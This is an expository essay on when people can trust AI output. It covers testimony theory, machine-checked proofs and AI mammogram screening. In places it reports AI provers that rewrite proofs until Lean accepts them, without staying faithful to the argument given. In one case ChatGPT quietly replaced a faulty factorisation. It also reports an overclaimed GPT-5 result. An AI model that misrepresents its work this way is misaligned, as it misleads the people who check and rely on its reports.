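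Another obstacle is the idea that a hearer can know something on a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Philosophers call the corresponding principle for inference counter-closure, on which a person who deduces a conclusion from a premise knows the conclusion only if she knows the premise. If the chatbot has no beliefs, it knows nothing, and if the principle for testimony is right, the engineer could not learn from it that the bolt will hold, however accurate it was.

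Both principles face counterexamples. Suppose the chatbot slightly overstates the bolt's strength as 50 kilonewtons, and the engineer concludes that it will hold 30. She cannot know the premise, because it is false, but she seems to know the conclusion because the error is so small compared with her safety margin. Jennifer Lackey's counterexample for testimony is a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils appear to gain knowledge that she lacks. Lackey concludes that for a hearer to gain knowledge, the statement must be reliable, but the speaker need not know that it is true.

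Iizuka retells Graham's counterexample of Alan, an alien whose language is English with the colour words reversed and who unknowingly wears lenses that reverse colours. Alan sees the sky as yellow, and since his word for yellow is "blue", he says that the sky is blue. He is mistaken about the sky's colour, but his listeners can learn it from him because the two errors always cancel out. If someone removed the lenses, everything he told people about colours would be wrong. Similarly, a developer could make a chatbot's answers wrong by correcting one of two faults that had been cancelling each other.

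A defender of the testimony principle can reply that biologists knew about evolution, so the teacher was passing on their knowledge. A chatbot that repeats a figure from a strength table might likewise pass on what the table's compilers knew. But this reply does not cover a calculation for a joint that nobody has designed before, because nobody already knew the result. The principle cannot hold for readings, since people learn results that nobody knew before from pocket calculators. If it held only for testimony, the engineer could know the result from a calculator but might not know it from a chatbot that ran the same calculation and stated the result in a sentence. It is hard to see why stating it in a sentence should make that difference.

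### Who answers for the claim

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that machines cannot assert anything because they cannot bear responsibility. They rely on Robert Brandom's theory that to assert something is to commit oneself. Someone who claims that an object is made entirely of copper is also committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium, and she owes reasons to anyone who challenges her. The commitment extends to action. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no idea that she should leave, so she has not grasped what she said. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's outputs by themselves give no one a reason for belief, a problem they call the testimony gap. In their view, a person has to vouch for the machine before others can rely on it.

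Brandom's best-known illustration is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things. He allows that someone who hears a reliable parrot may infer that something red is present, as she might from a photocell. But he holds that she cannot take over a claim from the parrot and reason from it, because the parrot has not made one. Sparrow and Flenady put AI output in the same class as the parrot's squawks.

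This concession weakens their conclusion that machine output gives no reason for belief. If the engineer has compared 500 of the chatbot's answers with test results and found them correct, she has a reason to believe the next answer of the same kind, whether or not the developer vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady would say that she is now responsible for the belief. They also accept that a record of reliability may be enough without a full explanation of how the machine works, if the person who observed it has a history of sound judgement. So on their own account, the evidence comes from the machine's record, and vouching determines whom other people may challenge.

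Having someone vouch for an AI system's figures protects nobody if that person has no evidence for them. Suppose a manager makes a junior engineer sign for hundreds of AI-generated figures that he cannot verify. His signature does not make any of them more likely to be right. If someone disputes a figure, he can only reply that the machine produced it, which Sparrow and Flenady think excuses him at best and does not justify the figure. They warn that it may be unjust to hold people responsible for claims they could not stand behind. Freiman calls the wider difficulty a problem of "many hands", because responsibility for an output is spread over the people and institutions behind the system, and leaves its exact distribution to future work.

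The same concern has led some people to claim that generated text is not testimony even when a person passes it on. If a colleague pastes a chatbot's answer into an email to the engineer, she may be reading something that nobody has thought through and nobody will defend. A common reply is that people are often unreliable too. They repeat falsehoods and defend them stubbornly, and a textbook's dead author can't answer further questions, whereas a chatbot can. On this view, people should check doubtful sources of either kind.

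The reply is right that being human does not make a source accurate. But the engineer should compare the AI system with the person she would otherwise ask, who calculates bolted joints for a living, rather than with people in general. Asking the system further questions also has limited value if it only produces more text from the same process, whereas her colleague can walk to the workshop and read the grade on the bolt's head.

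### Which question bears on checking

Classifying the chatbot's answer as testimony would not make the bolt any more likely to hold, but it can affect which tests come to mind. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a colleague may ask it whether it is sure, while someone who thinks of it as an instrument is more likely to try it on bolts of known strength and to change the bolt grade in the question from 8.8 to 4.6 to see whether the answer changes. The second approach gives an error rate and doesn't require deciding what the chatbot is.

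Whether the engineer can gain knowledge from the chatbot's answer bears directly on checking, because it depends on how reliable or stable the output is and how well she can detect its errors. Marchal and colleagues propose that an AI system should supply an audit trail with its conclusions, including the evidence and tools it used and the circumstances in which the conclusion would no longer hold. For the bolt, the trail would include the grade, the effective cross-section and the assumption of a steady pull. Even if the trail does not reflect how the chatbot reached its answer, the engineer can use it, because she can look up the two numbers and multiply them herself. She must also notice what the trail leaves out, such as the fact that a load that rises and falls thousands of times can break a bolt at well below its steady limit.

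Asking a second chatbot may add little. Marchal and colleagues suggest that a separate "verifier" agent might decide between two trustworthy agents that disagree, but warn that systems trained on overlapping data may come to weigh evidence in the same ways. If both chatbots learned to ignore the thread from the same web pages, then their agreement, unlike a pull test, is not an independent check.

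Knowing who is responsible for a claim helps the engineer when it means someone has already checked it. If a manufacturer tests samples from every batch of bolts and recalls faulty ones, she has a good reason not to test the bolts herself. A colleague's assurance that the chatbot is reliable could also give her a reason not to check its answer, depending on what he tested. If he tried last year's version on bolts under a sideways load, she still has to do the multiplication herself, because his test didn't cover her case.

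## Mathematical proofs produced by computers and AI systems

Some mathematical proofs depend on calculations too long for anyone to repeat by hand. The best-known example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced in 1976. The theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map on which neighbouring regions must have different colours. A computer had done a large part of the work, so mathematicians had to decide whether to accept the proof.

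### The four-colour theorem

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered one with as few regions as possible. They argued by hand that this map must contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. Their program showed that the map could contain none of them. In outline, the program went through the possible colourings of the ring of regions around each arrangement and tested whether it could extend them inwards, if necessary after swapping two colours along a chain of regions. When it could, a four-colouring of the rest of the map would give a four-colouring of the whole, so the map would not need a fifth colour.

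The program used to prove the four-colour theorem ran for more than a month, and nobody could follow all of its steps. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematics had therefore become an experimental subject. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, by Duede and Davey, reconstructs his argument. In their version, anyone who believes the theorem needs the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims, and only experience can support that premise because it is about a piece of equipment. On this view, people know the theorem much as Sosa's user knows the temperature, from a device's track record.

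Burge replied in 1998 with a comparison to memory. A mathematician who recalls establishing a step of a proof that morning is entitled to reason from it without adding a premise about the reliability of her memory, unless she has grounds to think she is misremembering. Burge thought that Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, because it did what they would have done themselves, only faster and without tiring. Engineers had to test the computer to establish that it was carrying out this reasoning, but in his view the tests were not part of the grounds for the theorem. A thermometer is different because trusting it means relying on something other than reasoning.

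This reply fits Appel and Haken better than it fits their readers, because Appel and Haken understood what the program was doing at each stage, while most other people had to take their word for it. Burge later held that the warrant for believing words is always partly empirical, and this presumably applies to printouts too. The entitlement could remain, but it would no longer be independent of the senses.

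Mathematicians gained confidence in the four-color theorem by checking it again in other ways. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof that used 633 arrangements and new programs. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research, working with Benjamin Werner, then rewrote the proof for a proof checker called Coq and finished in 2005. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. Gonthier's version covered the human part of the argument as well as the computer's, which mattered because Appel and Haken had needed to repair a mistake that a reader found in the part they did by hand.

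### Opaque models and transparent checkers

Duede and Davey accept Burge's argument for the 1976 program but deny that it extends to neural networks. They simplify the program's task to deciding whether four colours suffice for each of 1,834 graphs (diagrams of points joined by lines). They imagine that a mathematician gives this task to a neural network trained on graphs of known colourability that has never made a mistake in testing. The network classifies every graph as four-colourable. The mathematician may know which graph the network is processing, but not what procedure it is following, so she cannot say that it is doing her reasoning for her.

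She still has good evidence from the network's record, as she would for a genius whose results are always right but whose explanations nobody can follow. Duede and Davey don't think such evidence amounts to mathematical knowledge. Even someone who finds that too strict has a practical reason to want more than a good record, because one misclassified graph among the 1,834 would ruin the proof. A network that misclassifies one graph in a thousand would pass a test on 1,000 graphs without a mistake more than a third of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have only about a 16 per cent chance of classifying all 1,834 correctly.

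The opacity matters less if the model also produces something that people can check. Duede and Davey cite a search for cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, where no three points lie on a line, including lines that wrap round the edges. Researchers had a language model write programs to generate these sets, scored the results, and gave the better programs back to the model to improve. They eventually obtained a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. A mathematician can confirm that no three of the 512 points lie on a line without knowing how the model found them.

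For a proof too long to read, Duede and Davey propose a proof checker that works as a person would, so that at any moment one could say what it is doing, such as confirming that inference 15,435 applies a standard rule. If the checker reports no errors, the mathematician can rely on it as Appel and Haken relied on their program, even if she has no idea how the AI model found the proof. Her warrant for accepting the proof comes from the checker, not the model. This seems right, provided that the checker worked on the statement she wanted to know about.

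### What Lean checks

The proof checker behind most of the recent AI results is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user first needs a definition of "even". Lean's main library defines an even number as one that equals some number added to itself. The user then states that for all numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. Finally, she supplies a proof. If m is a + a and n is b + b, then m + n is (a + b) + (a + b), which is also a number added to itself.

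A mathematician using the proof assistant Lean can get a proof from any source, including a language model or one of Lean's own search tools. Lean converts the proof into a long chain of elementary steps and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks each step against the rules of logic. A correct kernel will not accept a false theorem, even if the language model or search tool makes a mistake. The kernel could have a bug, but it is short enough for specialists to study, and programmers have written separate checkers that anyone can run on the same proof.

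Users also need to know what the proof assumes. Lean lets people mark a step with the placeholder "sorry" to leave it unproved while they work on the rest, and lets them add axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes how one team checked for both. Language models wrote all the Lean code for a theorem behind a well-known result in quantum computing. Automatic tests confirmed that the code contained no unfinished steps and that the main theorem used only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program compared the theorem with a target statement that the team had written in advance.

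None of these tests could show that the target statement meant the same as the theorem in the original paper. The team therefore read the statement and every definition it depended on, down to Lean's basic vocabulary, with help from a mathematician who had co-written the original paper. They looked for conclusions that had become weaker in translation and for unintended assumptions.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

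Suppose someone wants to know whether a driver can cover 100 kilometres in less than an hour without averaging more than 50 kilometres per hour. This is impossible. She asks an AI system to settle the question in Lean, and it writes the statement that there is a real number t such that 0 ≤ t < 1 and 100/t ≤ 50, where t is the duration of the trip in hours and 100/t is the average speed. The system then finds a proof, and Lean accepts it.

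The proof takes t to be zero. In ordinary mathematics, 100/0 has no value, but Lean requires division to return a value for every pair of numbers, and its library defines division by zero as zero. A trip that takes no time therefore has an average speed of zero, which is below 50. The convention is logically sound because library theorems that need a non-zero divisor include that condition. The mistake is in the statement, which should have required t to be greater than zero. With that change, Lean would accept a proof that no such trip exists.

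Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about a trip assumed to take both less than one hour and more than two. That contradiction is easy to see, but one in a research paper might be spread over thirty technical conditions.

Assumptions can also be consistent with each other and still contain most of the content. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, states that its formal library "contains no Navier-Stokes object". The theorems concern sequences and functions of real numbers, and the equations enter only through the assumptions. This is legitimate, but a reader who knew only that a computer had checked the theorems could easily overestimate what it had checked.

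### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. A proof of any one of the four statements in the official text would qualify for the prize. Statements A and B are that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. Statements C and D are that the flow can break down, possibly with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid.

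On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem. About 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had worked together on the proof for 88 hours using an unreleased model. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest spirals into a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit, although the force on it stays smooth and its energy stays finite.

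The first difficulty is that the solution involves an external force pushing the fluid. Scientific American judged that OpenAI had solved the problem as Clay wrote it, but not the version many experts have in mind, in which nothing pushes the fluid. Even a perfectly faithful translation into Lean could not resolve this, because Clay's own wording differs from the question people wanted answered.

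Anyone can rerun the Lean proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) mentions a 17 September report from someone who had rebuilt the proof and audited its axioms. However, the paper reports finding no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had confirmed that the Lean statements matched Clay's statements C and D.

A further question is whether the Lean proof supports the argument in OpenAI's written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) introduce the problem with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because, when x is zero, the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean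 proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified the theorem even though the argument they had given ChatGPT was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one point, the written paper bounds the size of a function using four more derivatives than the result contains, while the closest Lean theorem needs five more and so proves something weaker. At another, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the bound and the method used to reach it. The researchers attribute such differences to how AI systems write Lean proofs. A system revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and it is not rewarded for staying close to the original argument. The researchers also argue that no computer can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That rules out a perfect general translator, but mathematicians can still compare a particular paper with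 its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The evidence for the theorem is therefore better than the evidence for the paper meant to explain it. Under its rules, Clay can award the prize only after publication in an approved outlet and a further two-year wait. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

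The version without an outside force also has a claimed answer. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper arguing that a calm fluid can break down with nothing pushing it. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that the proof had passed Lean's check, but that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the Lean statement matched the original problem. The proof also depended on a numerical certificate that the team had not released.

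OpenAI had outsiders check the Lean statement for another prize problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. The company claimed in October that its model had proved the first half of the problem, that the theory is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists compared the Lean statement with the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the formal proof runs to about a million lines, and the committee did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not published. The physicists' approval is therefore evidence that the Lean statement matches the problem, while the evidence that the proof is correct comes from Lean.

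### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and warns that some results without Lean proofs may contain errors.

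A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. One contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing proofs and correcting claims and assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae's November report credits outside experts.

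Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody had examined all the others. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the proofs that Lean has not checked. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. These would help others judge how well it would perform on a new problem, which they cannot do from a selection of its successes.

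The manuscripts are slow to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory, and found only seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw cited other authors better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reported that a senior colleague could not make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked ChatGPT about one of the most prominent results and got the answer that the result was a serious hallucination. Without a record of how often ChatGPT is right about research proofs, that answer is little more than a reason to check the paper more closely.

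The most ambitious claims in OpenAI's release include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about how hard some problems are for computers. Mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* covered the release in October.

Even a correct proof may not be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On the list he relied on, "open" meant that the list's keeper, Thomas Bloom, did not know of a solution. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. Lean would not have revealed the earlier publications, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

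### Why most technical claims have no proof checker

Lean's proof checking meets several of the conditions for unchecked reliance better than most instruments do. If someone changes a true statement into a false one, the old proof stops working and a correct kernel will accept no other. A faulty step produces an error message, whereas a faulty thermometer may read two degrees high without warning. Anyone who runs the same file through the same version of Lean gets the same result, regardless of how well the proof is written or whether readers like it. Nobody has measured the kernel's error rate as a laboratory measures a thermometer's, but specialists can read its code and compare it with other checkers.

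People still have to read the definitions, the statement and the assumptions. For a theorem about the sum of two even numbers, this takes a minute. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, also has a short statement. Lean's library already contained that statement when Alpöge announced in November 2026 that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a proof. Yang–Mills theory needs far more groundwork, and few people could tell whether a Lean definition describes it correctly. Everyone else has to take their word for it, so most readers' belief in a machine-checked theorem still rests partly on human testimony.

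Lean can settle whether a theorem is true because everything that bears on its truth is in the file. Few technical claims are so self-contained. Lean could verify that 84 times 580 is 48,720, and that a bolt with a strength of 48,720 newtons will hold a steady pull of 30,000 newtons. But no proof can establish that the bolt in the engineer's hand is grade 8.8, or that the steel matches the marking. Software comes closer, since programmers can prove that a program meets a written specification, though the specification may leave out something users need. Duede and Davey leave open how far similar checkers could help in the sciences. Such a checker could confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of measurements, but someone would still have to check that the measurements were right.

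## AI reading of mammograms

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have one about every two years, to find cancers while they are small. Software that reads mammograms resembles a thermometer more than a chatbot does, because it performs one narrow task, a hospital can keep using the same version, and later diagnoses show how often it was right.

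### From the image to the diagnosis

In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If a doctor then takes a tissue sample, the pathologist's report on it is the reference standard. Doctors don't take samples from women whose mammograms look normal, so the programme learns that it missed a cancer only if one is found later. A cancer that appears between two screenings is called an interval cancer.

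One widely studied system is Transpara, a neural network made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. These included more than 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers, some of them marked on earlier images in which radiologists had missed them. The developers therefore rewarded the system for matching biopsy results, whereas chatbot developers often reward answers that people like.

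Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10. The manufacturer set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. A 10 therefore means that an examination ranks among the most suspicious, but the woman may still be unlikely to have cancer. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marks suspicious areas on the image and scores each one. A system of this kind gives the same output whenever it receives the same image, unlike a chatbot that picks its words partly at random.

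### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

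The radiologists in the AI group could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read the image before switching on the marks. They were also told to recall the women with the highest 1 per cent of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, added the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

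| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The screening programme found 29 per cent more cancers with AI than without it, with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had more cancers that were still confined to the place where they began (68, against 45 in the control group), but no more of the low-grade kind that is least likely to cause harm. The AI group had fewer cases of invasive lobular cancer,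 which can be hard to see on a mammogram (31 against 40), but these numbers are too small to show that the software is worse at finding it.

The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent in the rate of interval cancers, and it did. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be a substantial reduction or a small increase.

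The sensitivity figures also leave out cancers that nobody has found. Screening found 338 of about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of about 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of tumours. The gap of about 65 could be due to chance, to undiscovered tumours in the control group, or to tumours in the AI group that would never have caused harm. Finding such a harmless tumour is called overdiagnosis, and it raises the measured sensitivity without helping the patient. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that none of the trial's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

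### What remains unknown about unsupervised reading

The trial tested Transpara together with radiologists. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and no group relied on the software alone. The specificity of 98.5 per cent therefore describes the performance of the software and radiologists together.

An earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues, covering the first 80,000 women, gives some idea of how much the radiologists contributed. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group, 2,875 had a score of 10, and 208 of these had cancer. Recalling everyone with a 10 would have meant recalling 2,667 women in whom nobody found cancer, or nearly 7 per cent of the women without a cancer diagnosis. The radiologists unnecessarily recalled 1.5 per cent. Even among the 490 women whom the software placed in its highest category, the radiologists recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

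A lower threshold would produce many more false alarms. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening*, a systematic review of seven retrospective studies, pooled results for Transpara at different thresholds. About 11 per cent of examinations were false positives at a threshold of 9 and about 72 per cent at a threshold of 3, although the lower threshold missed fewer cancers.

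Doing without radiologists looks safer when scores are low. Among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, screening found six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms. But the radiologist knew that the score was low, which may have made her less likely to recall anyone, and the six would not include any cancer that both she and the software missed. In retrospective studies of the same version of the software, only 45 per cent of interval cancers had received a score of 10 at the previous screening. Some of the others may have been invisible at that point, but a score below 10 still doesn't rule out a cancer that will soon cause symptoms.

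To learn how safe unsupervised reading is, researchers would have to let the software clear some women without a radiologist and follow those women for years. Doctors have tested AI without a specialist for diabetic eye disease. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 people in which the system had a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. For mammograms, Lång and colleagues also see a legal reason to keep a radiologist in charge of recall decisions, since it is unsettled who would be responsible if the software read alone.

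### Why most positive readings can be wrong

Suppose a system reads mammograms alone, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. Per 1,000 women, the system finds 5.4 of the 6 cancers (90 per cent) and gives a positive reading for 49.7 of the 994 women without cancer (5 per cent). About 55 women therefore get a positive reading, and about 5 of them have cancer.

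About nine in ten of the system's positive readings are wrong, even though it correctly clears 95 per cent of healthy women. Healthy women so outnumber women with cancer that a 5 per cent error rate among them produces far more positive readings than the cancers do. A woman who knows only the 95 per cent figure may wrongly conclude that her positive reading is 95 per cent certain.

The system is right in about 95 per cent of all its readings but in only 10 per cent of its positive ones, which is a practical case of the generality problem. The overall figure is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a machine that classed every woman as healthy would be right 99.4 per cent of the time without ever finding a cancer.

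The chance that a positive reading is correct also depends on who is having the scan. In a clinic for women with symptoms, perhaps 100 in 1,000 have cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the system would then give 90 correct positive readings and 45 false ones, so two-thirds of its positive readings would be right.

Scores allow a finer estimate of the chance of cancer than a plain positive or negative. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, screening found cancer in about 1 in 14 of those with a score of 10 and more than 1 in 4 of those in the highest category. Radiologists can improve on this by discarding false alarms, but in the full trial only 30.5 per cent of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer, compared with 25.5 per cent in the control group.

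A positive reading therefore justifies another test but is weak evidence that a woman has cancer. A biopsy is a nearly independent check, because harmless tissue that the software flags on an X-ray will not usually look like cancer under a microscope.

Negative readings are much safer to believe. In the example, about 945 women receive one, and fewer than one of them has cancer. Most of that safety comes from the rarity of the disease, since 994 of the 1,000 women were healthy. A woman whose cancer the system missed gets no sign of the error, because a wrongly low score looks just like a correct one. A software failure that leaves an examination without a score, as happened 368 times in MASAI, is easy to notice, and the mammogram goes back to ordinary reading.

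### When radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

A radiologist's review of the software's output protects patients only if she can reject its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag, makes this harder.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion called BI-RADS. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

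| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect would probably be different in a real clinic, because the AI system was fictitious, its error rate was far higher than a hospital would accept, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the comparison does not show how well they would have rated the same images unaided.

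Sánchez reports a later experiment, from 2026, in which Taib and colleagues had ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpret 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it. This suggests that readers take the absence of a mark as evidence that there is no cancer. Unlike Dratsch's experiment, this one measured how readers performed without AI, although the researchers again included an unusually large number of AI errors.

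Experience seems to protect readers from AI errors more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for bulges in the arteries. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 per cent among very experienced ones. With so few readers, this is only weak evidence that experts are immune to such errors.

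Radiologists can also be more critical of AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, after a first reading by either an AI system or another radiologist. When the first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI. The second readers also corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was a person or a machine. The result probably differs from Dratsch's partly because these radiologists had received a summary of the system's accuracy and common mistakes, instead of ten correct answers in a row. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

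Greater scrutiny did not make up for the software's additional false alarms. Final decisions were correct 80.8 per cent of the time when the AI read first and 85.0 per cent when a radiologist did. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors and introduced 68 new ones. They rejected 63 per cent of the AI's false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 per cent of those over benign lumps, which can look very much like cancer.

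Human readers influence each other in similar ways. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a study of British screening, found that second readers agreed more often with a first reader who had more experience than they did. In the Swedish region where MASAI took place, the second reader normally sees the first reader's assessment, so the trial did not compare AI with two fully independent opinions.

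The MASAI researchers deliberately used this kind of influence, hoping that a high score would make radiologists look harder and a low score would make them less likely to raise a false alarm. The unchanged rate of false alarms suggests that the radiologists did not simply follow the software's warnings. The interval cancers give no sign that the software made them complacent enough to miss more tumours overall, but it could have led them to miss some cancers while helping them find others.

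*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could send the case to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the software from influencing the radiologists' first judgement, but it saves less of their time if both still read every mammogram.

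### Changes in scanners, populations and software

An error rate measured in one hospital may not hold in another. A neural network works from pixel brightness, which can change with the scanner's detector or image processing even when the breast is the same. The MASAI trial used one manufacturer's scanners and one version of the Transpara software, in a country where radiologists recall few women. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether the software was equally accurate for different ethnic groups.

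The distribution of scores differed from the manufacturer's design. Among the first 80,000 women, 21 per cent of those in the AI group had a score of 1 and 7 per cent had a 10, although each score was meant to cover about a tenth. A hospital that based its staffing on the design would have expected about 4,000 double readings instead of 2,875. The researchers set the cut-off for the highest 1 per cent from the scores they observed.

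Individual doctors are badly placed to notice when a system performs poorly, because they see its results one patient at a time and cannot work out an error rate that way. Sánchez gives the example of a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

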